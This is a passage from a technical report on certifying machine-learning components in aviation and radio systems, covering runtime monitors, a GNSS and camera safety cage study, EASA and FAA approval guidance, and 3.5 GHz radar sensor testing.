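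Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the problem remains even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Suppose a detector's training data include signal strengths of 40.1 and 40.3. A new value of 40.2 may come from a familiar kind of signal, or from a kind that the detector should reject. More data make the gaps between values smaller, but infinitely many explanations still fit.

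A detector can recognize unfamiliar inputs if they are always at least a known distance from familiar ones. It can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is possible if the probability of different inputs changes smoothly.

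The amount of data needed can be enormous. Dividing the range of each measurement into ten parts gives 1,000 cells for a model with three measurements, but 10¹⁰⁰ for one with 100. Real signals occupy only a small fraction of those cells, which may be why detectors often work in practice, but engineers rarely know which ones. The distance assumption can also fail, because a jammed recording without a telltale tone may closely resemble a clean one.

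Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations. An assurance case that relies on a detector should therefore state which unfamiliar conditions the detector covers and include tests of the detector under those conditions.

### How many errors get past a monitor?

The rate of dangerous errors that get through is

P(model makes an error) × P(monitor misses it, given the error)

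If a model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, 5 in 100,000 uses end in an undetected error. If the monitor tends to fail on the same inputs as the model and misses half of the errors, the rate is 5 in 10,000, ten times as high.

The probability that a monitor catches an error has to be estimated from the model's own errors. A monitor might catch 95% of test faults but miss most of the errors the model makes, especially if both use the same image and training data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating learned components leaves them open to shared faults, which is a reason to use different algorithms or sensors.

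If this model makes one error in 1,000 approaches, the monitor can miss at most one error in 5,000 for the system to meet the Category I limit of 2×10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, to show this, the monitor would have to detect all of 15,000 independent errors. Ordinary operation would take 15 million approaches to produce that many errors, which is as many as a direct test of the whole system would need. Engineers can inject faults to save time, but the result then covers only the kinds of fault they inject.

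False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose its score follows a bell curve for good outputs, and another bell curve three standard deviations higher for dangerous errors. Moving the rejection threshold then has these effects:

| Good outputs rejected | Dangerous errors missed | Missed errors per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 88 |
| 1% | 25% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 536 |
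| 0.001% | 90% | 897 |

If the user has no guidance after a rejection, rejecting 5% of good outputs reduces availability to about 95%, below even ICAO's loosest Category I figure of 99%. The strictest figure, 99.999%, lets the monitor reject at most 0.001% of outputs, and at that setting it catches only a tenth of the errors.

A good fallback keeps the service available, but it can also fail. If it fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, it adds about 51 failures per million to the first row of the table, for a total of 139. A more sensitive monitor that rejected 20% of good outputs would miss only about 15 errors per million, but the fallback would add about 200 failures, so the system would be less safe even though the monitor caught more errors.

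### A safety cage for a car's position

*A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, presented by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues at the SAFECOMP safety conference in 2026, tested a monitor for a car that finds its position from satellites and cameras. Two neural networks found and matched details in successive camera images to work out how far the car had moved. Camera errors accumulate over a journey, while satellites give an absolute position, but tunnels and tall buildings often block their signals.

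A rule-based "safety cage" gives the satellite and camera positions each a weight between 0 and 1, and a filter combines them. The cage sets the satellite weight to 0 if the protection level is too large for the width of the road, using a three-second window. It sets the camera weight to 0 if an image freezes for two seconds or a camera stops responding for ten. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 140 metres in ten seconds. Other rules lower the weights gradually, for example when the cameras find far fewer details than in recent images. If both sources fail their checks, the cage sends the car's controller a critical alarm.

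Gomez and colleagues ran 360 simulated scenarios in cities, forests and tunnels, in varied weather. Each included one injected fault, either a shortage of visible satellites or a black or frozen camera image. The table shows each run's root-mean-square position error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Position source | Median run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
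| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |
| Both, with fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Both, with the safety cage | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |

Most of the improvement in a typical run came from using two sources. The cage helped mainly in bad runs, where it cut the largest error from 660 to 84 metres, and the gains were greatest while a fault was active. An 84-metre error could still put the car on the wrong street. The cameras alone usually tracked short movements more accurately than the cage did.

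Gomez and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand using some of the test scenarios, which may make the results look better than they should. The injected faults didn't include spoofing, which can leave the protection level small while the position is wrong. A tunnel blocks satellites and darkens the images at the same time, and the car had no inertial sensor to track its position in the meantime. The study reports position errors instead of missed faults and false alarms, so it can't supply the probabilities in the calculation above. Gomez and colleagues plan to add inertial sensors and a protection level for the combined position.

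### Drift that no single input reveals

A monitor that compares each measurement with recent ones can miss a slow change. The safety cage halves the weight of the satellite position when the protection level reaches 1.5 times its average over the last 20 steps. If the protection level grew by 1% per step, it would nearly triple in 100 steps but never exceed that average by more than about 10%. The fixed limit based on road width covers this case. Other systems also need a fixed reference, such as data from the model's original tests.

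The best evidence of drift is a comparison with true answers. A mobile network gets many of these almost at once, because error-checking codes show whether a block of data arrived intact. A jamming detector may never get them unless someone investigates. Suppose staff check 100 of its recordings a day and its error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. In one day they would find about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. Over 30 days they would find about 60 instead of 30, which is clear evidence. If the error rate doubled from one in 100,000 to two, collecting the same evidence would take over 80 years.

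Operators can also look for signs of model failure without knowing the correct answers. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) proposes comparing live data with the training data, with a fast local controller for fallback and a slower process for retraining. The comparison can detect new inputs but misses concept shift, where familiar inputs need different answers. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025), written from a network operator's perspective, lists handover failures and packet loss among the measures to watch. These reveal harm from any cause, but only after it has affected users.

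A system can also run a conventional method alongside the model. When VERITAS detects a change, it starts a conventional receiver and compares how confident the two receivers are about the same bits. If the neural receiver appears to be doing worse, VERITAS starts retraining it. The comparison doesn't need the true bits, but it can mislead if the neural receiver is confidently wrong, as Elnashar's was when a phone sent a third pilot.

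Statistical methods that estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the true answers are less dependable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods using 1,444 models and 29 datasets with changed conditions. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for every kind of real-world change. Operators therefore need to check some answers, including ones that raised no alarm.

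### People as the fallback

ASTM's standard allows a person to be the fallback. People can have information that the monitor lacks, since a pilot can look out of the window and a controller can ask an aircraft for its position. But to take over safely, they need time, practice and a reason to believe the alarm.

People who must take over from a reliable model get little practice at it. A pilot who flies five approaches a week with a landing aid that errs once in 1,000 approaches will see an error about once in four years. Most alarms may also be false. With the model in the earlier example, a monitor that catches 95% of errors and rejects 1% of good outputs raises about 950 genuine alarms and 9,990 false ones per million uses. ASTM advises designers to minimise false alarms because they undermine confidence in the system.

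Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in North America, Europe, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa for a doctorate. Writing in allAfrica in August 2026, Hendrikse reports complacency, over-reliance on automation and fading manual skills. Hendrikse also reports that workload rises when automation fails, and controllers may no longer have the experience to handle it. No participant knew how their operation already used AI. Most said they worked around the limits of automated systems, and Hendrikse links such workarounds to incidents in which aircraft came too close together.

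The survey records what controllers reported and doesn't measure how much skill they lost. Hendrikse also cites a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022, but the previous year included pandemic restrictions on flying, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

The survey suggests what training should cover. Controllers said their courses hadn't fully prepared them for the automated systems, and some procedures dated from older equipment. Regular practice without the model, at realistic workloads, would address both the loss of skill and the sudden increase in work. Staff also need to know which tools use learned models and how those models fail. Hendrikse didn't test these remedies, so we don't know how much they would help.

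Better alerts can save time by showing people what has failed and what to do. An alert that identified spoofing, for example, would warn crews not to trust a position that looks normal. But an alert only helps someone who can respond. Neither the F-16's audible warnings nor the instructor's calls roused the unconscious pilot. In the landing example, the pilot's response and the aircraft's recovery took five of the eight seconds. An automatic climb would save part of that time, but every false alarm would then make the aircraft abandon a good landing.

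## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

Aviation authorities ask for evidence that a developer specified, wrote and tested software with a level of care that matches the harm a failure could do. They rarely ask the developer to measure how often the software fails. This approach works only if engineers have written down what the software should do in each situation, but a learned model gets most of its behaviour from data. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore want additional evidence for learned models. As of late 2026, most of their expectations are still in guidance, proposals and a draft standard.

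### How conventional software gets approved

Approval starts with a safety assessment, in which engineers work out the worst effect of a function failing or giving a wrong output. The severity of that effect sets the software's *assurance level*. DO-178C is the standard for airborne software, and DO-278A (ED-109A in Europe) covers ground systems for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management, such as radar trackers.

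| Worst effect of a failure | Airborne level | Ground level | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | AL 1 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | AL 2 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | AL 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | AL 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| None | E | AL 6 | none | none |

The limits are for large airliners, and the last column is calculated from them using the rule of three. Ground services set their own limits, and DO-278A has an extra level, AL 4, between its equivalents of levels C and D.

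The limits apply to whole systems. For software, a higher DO-178C level means the developer must meet more objectives, from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A. DO-178C doesn't treat these levels as failure rates, and nobody claims to have shown by testing that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Much of that work is tracing requirements to code and tests. For example, a receiver may have to warn the pilot when the protection level exceeds the alert limit or the satellite data are out of date. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, link each to the lines of code that implement it, and link those lines to tests. They can then find any requirement that has no code and any code that serves no requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers must check how the software copes with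 equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

Engineers then measure how much of the code the tests have run. Level C requires them to run every statement, which one test that triggers the warning might do. Level B also requires them to test both outcomes of each decision, so they need a second test in which no warning appears. Level A also requires them to show that each condition can trigger the warning by itself, which takes three tests.

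### Where the method breaks down

This last check is almost useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. A runway detector could pass the check with a single photograph taken in sunshine, without being tested in fog.

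Tracing requirements also fails, because engineers can write "find the four corners of the runway" but can't break that down into a requirement for each of several million parameters. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also warn of differences between the computers that train a model and the smaller ones that run it on an aircraft. For example, rounding the parameters to save memory can change the model's outputs.

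DO-178C remains useful for the program that runs the network, because engineers can specify its multiplications and additions, trace them to code and test them. But the program can do all the arithmetic correctly and still label a taxiway as a runway because of the network's parameters. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that safety assurance for such systems can't rely on traditional design assurance.

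### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's main addition is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the way a model learns from data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. In outline, the work goes as follows:

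1. Engineers write requirements for the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs, and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, check them against that domain, and separate the training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the model, freeze it and test it on data that played no part in training.
4. They convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's hardware and show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
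5. They install it and test the complete system against the original requirements.

EASA set out detailed objectives for these steps in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, and Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several of them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's later proposal for formal rules, the agency describes what it wants for the operational domain and monitoring.

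| Subject | What the developer must do | Who supplies the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Data (objectives DM-07 and DM-08) | Define quality requirements, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against them | Developer |
| Performance (LM-02 and LM-05) | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Developer |
| Generalisation (LM-04) | Give quantifiable bounds on how the model will do on new data | Developer |
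| Robustness | Show that the model tolerates small input changes and adverse conditions | No common limit |
| Conversion (LM-06) | Document every change made for the aircraft's hardware and show that it does no harm | No common limit |
| Operational domain | Define the conditions of use and show that the data represent them | Developer |
| Monitoring | Define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records | Developer |

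None of these objectives sets one required error rate for all systems, which is reasonable because a rate that is tolerable for a cruise-altitude adviser could be disastrous for a landing aid. The required rate has to come from the system's safety assessment, as it did for Durand and colleagues' runway detector. The developer then has to show that the model meets it. The generalisation objective helps with this less than its wording suggests, because the bounds that the MLEAP project calculated for its two larger networks were too loose to guarantee anything. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers in practice combine such theory with extensive tests on varied data.

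How much of this work a system needs depends partly on how much authority it has. EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the last column are not EASA's.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting old interference recordings for research |
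| 1 | Assists a person | Showing a pilot the position computed from a runway image |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steering the autopilot with that position while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing a drone |

EASA considers the severity of a failure separately from these levels, as it does for conventional systems, because the levels don't measure danger. For example, a Level 1 display that misplaces the runway in fog could do more harm than a Level 2 system that tunes a cabin radio.

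Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in components at Level A or B, which cover the most dangerous uses. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the model is one part of a larger system. Regulators generally class undetected false guidance on a Category I approach as hazardous, which corresponds to Level B, so a camera-based model couldn't yet replace the existing guidance by itself.

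The cap makes statistical evidence much easier to obtain. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect the 300,000 failure-free hours for a Level C limit in one year, but would need 100 years to collect enough for Level B.

### From guidance to rules

In Issue 02, EASA describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. The agency can apply them to a particular project through a formal record called a Certification Review Item, but it does not promise approval to developers who follow them.

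Binding rules would come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal includes the data and monitoring requirements in the table and would also prevent certified systems from learning during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

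The notice sets out general requirements for all of aviation. A second notice is meant to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic services and other fields. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said the second notice was due in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 10 September 2026) described the agency as moving towards requirements for specific fields. An EASA paper from the same month lists the first notice among the agency's recent work, but not a second. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

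On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It would extend the guidance to Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Reinforcement learning needn't conflict with the ban on learning in service, because developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

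### What must an applicant bring?

EASA's September paper includes questions that an authority could ask an applicant before they discuss a route to approval. The questions are also a reasonable checklist for developers. The table paraphrases them and gives an example of a useful answer for a camera-based landing aid.

| Area | EASA's questions | What the developer of a landing aid might bring |
|---|---|---|
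| Intended function | What task does the system support, and which decisions can it influence? Where does its domain end, and what should nobody use it for? | A statement that it advises pilots in daylight, on paved runways with standard markings, and must not drive an autopilot |
| Safety impact | What risk does it introduce? Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how does it feed into the safety assessment? | Separate error rates for haze, low sun and wet runways, each compared with the rate that the safety assessment allows |
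| AI assurance | How did the developer select, label and protect the data? Do they represent the domain? How does testing show performance, generalisation and robustness? | The origin of every image, checks on the labels, and results for the exact model version at airports absent from training |
| Human role | How do alerts, explanations, override and training work? Is the person's role realistic when things go wrong, and who is responsible? | Timed trials in which pilots receive a late warning and have to take over |
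| Monitoring | How will the operator detect and handle drift, declining performance, cyber threats, misuse and incidents? | Regular comparisons with an independent position, and a rule for withdrawing the model |
| Access for the authority | What expertise, documents and test evidence does the authority need, and what needs independent assessment? | Access to the model and data, and a test set that the developer has never seen |

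The questions about data would have exposed the weakness of the jamming classifiers that failed when moved between the two Norwegian test areas. Their developers would have had to say whether recordings from one area represented every place where the receiver would work. The questions are less likely to expose an accidental cue, such as the amplifier's tone, because an applicant could answer them all honestly without knowing that the model relied on it.

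EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. The person also needs enough time and training to use an override.

The September paper applies similar reasoning to software tools. A tool may need no approval of its own if people independently check everything it produces. If they rely on its output in a safety-related activity, the tool should go through a qualification process that matches the risk. A program that automatically labels runway images could fall under either rule, depending on whether people independently check every label.

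### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the seven principles in the agency's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA wants to use existing approval methods where they are adequate, and to accept AI only with strong evidence of safety and preferably some safety benefit. It holds designers responsible for a system's behaviour and warns against treating AI as a person. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, and will start with the learned ones. Early uses should have low criticality, and experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide experience. The FAA looks to industry standards for detailed methods.

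One early case was a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot can ignore its advice, so it needed only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in a formal issue paper on how this evidence could show compliance with the regulations, but that agreement isn't an approval to install the product. The network was treated no more leniently for being a small part of a larger piece of software.

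In later meetings with industry, the FAA named six characteristics that a developer should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the finished model:

- how closely its outputs match the correct answers in the modelling data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the error to expect in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much a small change in the input alters the output;
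- whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs.

This list is closer than EASA's objectives to the quantities a safety assessment needs, though it doesn't set limits either. The FAA calls any output inside the domain "intended" and any output outside it "unintended". A jamming detector that relies on a receiver's tone can give wrong outputs well inside its declared domain. Those outputs would still count as "intended", so developers would have to find the fault through the measurements of error.

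The FAA is introducing SMART, an AI traffic management tool meant for control towers and airline operations centres. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on 13 October 2026. They asked it to review the tool and how the FAA assessed its risks. The lawmakers fear that SMART could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", though their letter doesn't establish that it has made such errors. The outside review they want is much like the independent assessment that EASA suggests for other applicants.

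### A joint standard, still in draft

A shared standard could spare developers from satisfying two different sets of expectations. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would fit between the existing standards for whole systems and those for individual software and hardware items, including DO-178C and DO-278A.

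SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. The standard covers airborne and ground systems, with or without a crew, but only models that are trained offline on labelled data and don't change in service. Developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level above C for airborne systems or AL 3 for ground systems. It doesn't cover cybersecurity or human factors.

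Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Reports on human factors and cybersecurity have the same target. Use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027.

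The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking. The FAA's more basic objection, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on what the finished model can do.

The committee's presentation gives a partial answer. It describes the standard as performance-based, with requirements set for the whole system and development controls meant to limit errors and unintended behaviour. The committee treats a deployed model as software that must meet its requirements to qualify.

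The FAA has good reason to insist on testing the finished model. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers all came from the same process, so even a perfect record of that process wouldn't show which one classifies corrupted images most accurately. Process records are still useful because they can show that all the training images came from four airports, or that test images leaked into the training set, which a good test score would hide.

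### Objections from developers and pilots

Almost every requirement in EASA's approach depends on the operational domain, since developers can't show that data are representative without saying what the data should represent. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object that EASA gives developers too little guidance on defining this domain. They propose a method that separates the domain of the whole system from that of the model inside it. For a jamming detector, the system's domain might list airports and phases of flight, while the model's would need signal strengths, amplifier settings and antenna types. An omission from the model's domain would also leave a gap in the data and the tests.

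The September paper tells authorities to ask about the domain's boundaries, but it doesn't explain how a developer should find them. EASA's rulemaking may eventually address this, since its terms of reference include general guidance material and acceptable ways to comply, with adaptations for each field of aviation.

Manufacturers are concerned about cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that proving the same model safe twice, once for each authority, could make some useful systems too expensive to field. They give no figure, and their employers would benefit from a single process. The two authorities have pledged to cooperate and make full use of an existing agreement on recognising each other's findings. EASA also says the amount of evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

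Some people in industry think machine learning needs less special treatment. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford, who argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they built it. That argument is sound but incomplete, because engineers can use the structure of conventional code to decide which behaviours to test, but they need other ways to choose tests for a learned model.

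Halldale's article reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any rule that could give AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or trace how they reach their decisions. It also fears that a model operating outside its domain might produce a made-up answer with no warning to the crew. EASA replies that its proposal requires explanations and user-centred design, so that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene. It also points to the ban on learning in service and the initial cap on criticality.

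This only partly answers the objection. EASA accepts that fully understanding a model may be impossible and expects additional safety measures when it is, but the pilots would keep such a model out of safety-critical work. Explanations also have limited value as evidence. A heatmap that highlights the parts of an image that led to a model's answer might reveal that a runway detector is relying on a nearby sign, but it can't show how often the detector will be wrong.

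The two sides also disagree about where this should lead, since Level 2 already allows automatic decisions and Proposed Issue 03 considers flights with no human present. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. Unease extends beyond pilots' unions. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA survey on AI ethics in which 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one proposed use.

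### What authorities have approved

Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, has approved a system developed with machine learning for an Embraer aircraft. Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System warns pilots that they may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. With the approval, ANAC issued a special condition for neural networks and machine learning, which it announced on 29 December 2025 (ANAC, 2025). A special condition is a rule for features that existing regulations don't cover.

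EASA has since approved the system of that name for Embraer's E-Jet E2 family, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). During the final approach, the system repeatedly compares the runway available with the distance needed to stop, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability, and on the state of the runway. If the distance looks too short, it alerts the crew, who decide whether to abandon the landing or, after touchdown, brake differently. The article doesn't mention machine learning, so the only evidence that the system has a learned component is ANAC's announcement.

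This alert is an easier case than a landing camera. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, engineers can calculate stopping distances independently, and the crew still has its ordinary landing calculations if the alert fails. A missed or false alert can still contribute to an accident, but the system doesn't steer the aircraft.

Camera-based systems are taking longer. PilotEye, from the avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, uses neural networks to spot other aircraft and drones that may not broadcast their positions. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the application in parallel, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. The pilots' association AOPA reported that the technology had passed two of four audits, with the third starting in summer 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA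 would probably approve runway overrun alerts first, then traffic detection. CAPA's briefing on the June 2026 consultation still described certification of an AI traffic detector as a possibility, with safety assessment continuing after it entered service.

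## What evidence do radio regulators and network operators ask for?

Radio regulators approve equipment mainly by measuring what it does. A laboratory checks how much power a transmitter puts into its own channel, how much leaks into neighbouring channels, and how well a receiver withstands unwanted signals. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on accredited laboratories for most of this testing. In the European Union, manufacturers can usually declare that a product complies if it meets the standards of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Neither process normally requires a manufacturer to explain how a device reaches its decisions, so a learned model must meet the same limits as hand-written software.

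Measurement works well for leakage because engineers can use physics to predict which settings are likely to be worst, such as full power at the edge of a band. Equipment that must recognise another user's signal is harder to test, because that signal can vary in many more ways. Some 5 GHz Wi-Fi devices must recognise radar and leave its channel, and the FCC has tested them with artificial radar pulses since 2006. In the 3.5 GHz band, American regulators made a sharing system depend on this kind of detection.

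### Testing the 3.5 GHz radar sensors

Commercial networks share 3550–3700 MHz with naval radars. When coastal sensors detect a radar, they alert a spectrum-sharing controller, which moves nearby commercial transmitters to other frequencies, reduces their power or turns them off. NTIA's *New First-of-Its-Kind Report Provides Analysis of Early CBRS Deployment Data* counted 128,351 active commercial transmitters in the affected counties in January 2023.

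Sanders, Carroll and colleagues (2017), in *Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices*, set out how NTIA-ITS would test the sensors for the FCC. A sensor must report a radar within 60 seconds, with 99% probability, when the radar's pulses reach it at −89 dBm per megahertz, or about a trillionth of a watt. It must also manage this against background noise 100 times weaker than the pulses. The test goes as follows:

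1. Engineers usually connect a signal generator to the sensor by cable, bypassing its antenna.
2. A program picks a random pulse length, pulse rate and number of pulses from one of five classes. One class resembles a radar already in service, and the other four imitate possible future radars.
3. The generator sends one burst of pulses, like those a sensor receives as a radar's beam sweeps past. The sensor has five seconds to report it.
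4. The engineers repeat this about 100 times for each class. If the sensor passes, they repeat the round with added noise.

According to Critical Comms' *Tests completed on CBRS spectrum sharing model*, the FCC certified the first sensors in late April 2019.

The 99% requirement applies to reporting the radar within a minute, so a sensor can miss many individual bursts and still meet it. The radar in service sweeps past about every four seconds. Suppose fading leaves nine usable sweeps in a minute and one detection is enough for a report. A sensor that catches only 40% of bursts would then report the radar 99% of the time, provided its misses are independent. Misses caused by random noise might be independent, but a learned detector that doesn't recognise a certain pulse shape could miss it on every sweep.

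### What does a pass prove?

About 100 trials per class is a small sample. Sanders and colleagues chose it because the measured success rate of a sensor that succeeds 99% of the time would have a standard error of one percentage point. A sensor with a 3% failure rate would still have about a one in five chance of failing at most once in 100 trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The complete test has ten rounds, which makes it much harder to pass by luck, but a weakness that affects only one class can show up in only two rounds.

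Applicants can obtain the program that generates the pulses and get up to a week of practice in the laboratory before the formal test. This helps engineers find ordinary faults. The program would also let the developer of a learned detector generate unlimited training data from the same distribution as the test. Like any held-out test result, a pass would then give little evidence about performance on pulses outside the distribution tested, which here means outside the five classes. Sanders and colleagues expected to change the classes, with reasonable notice to industry, if new radars exceeded the classes' limits.

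The laboratory made one such change within months. *Further Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Sole and colleagues, 2018) explains that some future radars will change frequency along a curve during each pulse, rather than along a straight line as in the original test pulses. The laboratory therefore replaced 10 of the 100 pulses in each of three classes. All 30 new pulses use the same curve, which was measured from one radar and stretched to different lengths and widths. Even if a sensor detected all 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for such pulses would be about 10%.

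The noise is also artificial. Sanders and colleagues (2017) used Gaussian noise to represent commercial transmitters because real LTE (4G) signals switch on and off unpredictably and have no well-defined average power. They argue that Gaussian noise is the worst case for interference testing. It may be the worst case for hiding a radar pulse, but a learned detector could also treat any signal with more structure than noise as radar. Such a detector would pass the test and then raise false alarms whenever a phone mast was busy.

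The results table in the test procedure has no column for false alarms, so a sensor that always reported radar could score 100%. Baduwal and Paudel (2026), in *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band*, say that FCC rules don't strictly limit false alarms either. This makes sense for the Navy, because a missed radar could be dangerous, while a false alarm mainly takes the channel away from commercial users. Sensor makers and network operators are left to decide how many false alarms to accept.

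Laboratory tests cannot fully reproduce some conditions. For example, a second radar operating just below the shared band can leak pulses that overlap those the sensor has to detect. The 2018 procedure includes 25 trials of this, but Sanders and colleagues call the problem "unbounded" and say that fully reproducing it would require two ships operating their radars near a real sensor.

The FCC checks separately where sensors are placed. In *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce the Approval* (27 August 2026), the agency approved one operator's sensors for ten protected areas in Alaska. The approval covers only the configurations in the operator's June filing, and the operator must report any change to the sensors' parameters. The FCC doesn't say in the notice whether retraining a detector would count as a change. By contrast, under EASA's proposed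 aviation rules, every retrained model would be a controlled, documented change.

### Learned detectors in the laboratory

A certificate doesn't show whether a sensor contains a learned detector, because the test is the same either way. Researchers have studied such detectors, though. *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, by Caromi, Hale and colleagues, lists machine-learning radar detection among the contributions of NIST, the US standards institute. Baduwal and Paudel report that conventional matched filters, which look for a known pulse shape, can meet the 99% requirement when the signal has that shape. They also find that neural networks handle varied pulses and interference better, but may do worse on signals unlike their training data.

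The best laboratory results far exceed the FCC's requirement. *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (Khan, Kulhandjian and Roy, 2025) reports 99% detection when noise and 5G interference are about three times as strong as the radar pulses. The FCC requires 99% detection only when noise and interference are 100 times weaker than the pulses. The researchers used simulated signals and a few radios placed 1 to 8 feet apart, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform on a coast with unfamiliar radars.

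In *PERFECT*, Khan, Baduwal and colleagues (2026) tested how a radar detector trained at one site performs at others. They simulated five coastal sensors that received different mixtures of two radar types, trained a network on each sensor's data, and tested each network on all five. The task was to detect radar pulses that overlapped with commercial signals.

| Network trained at | Overlaps detected at the same sensor | Lowest share at another sensor | Accuracy at the same sensor |
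|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 98.0% | 87.5% | 99.1% |
| Sensor 2 | 98.7% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| Sensor 3 | 98.0% | 59.0% | 99.0% |
| Sensor 4 | 98.7% | 94.5% | 87.2% |
| Sensor 5 | 98.4% | 74.2% | 98.4% |

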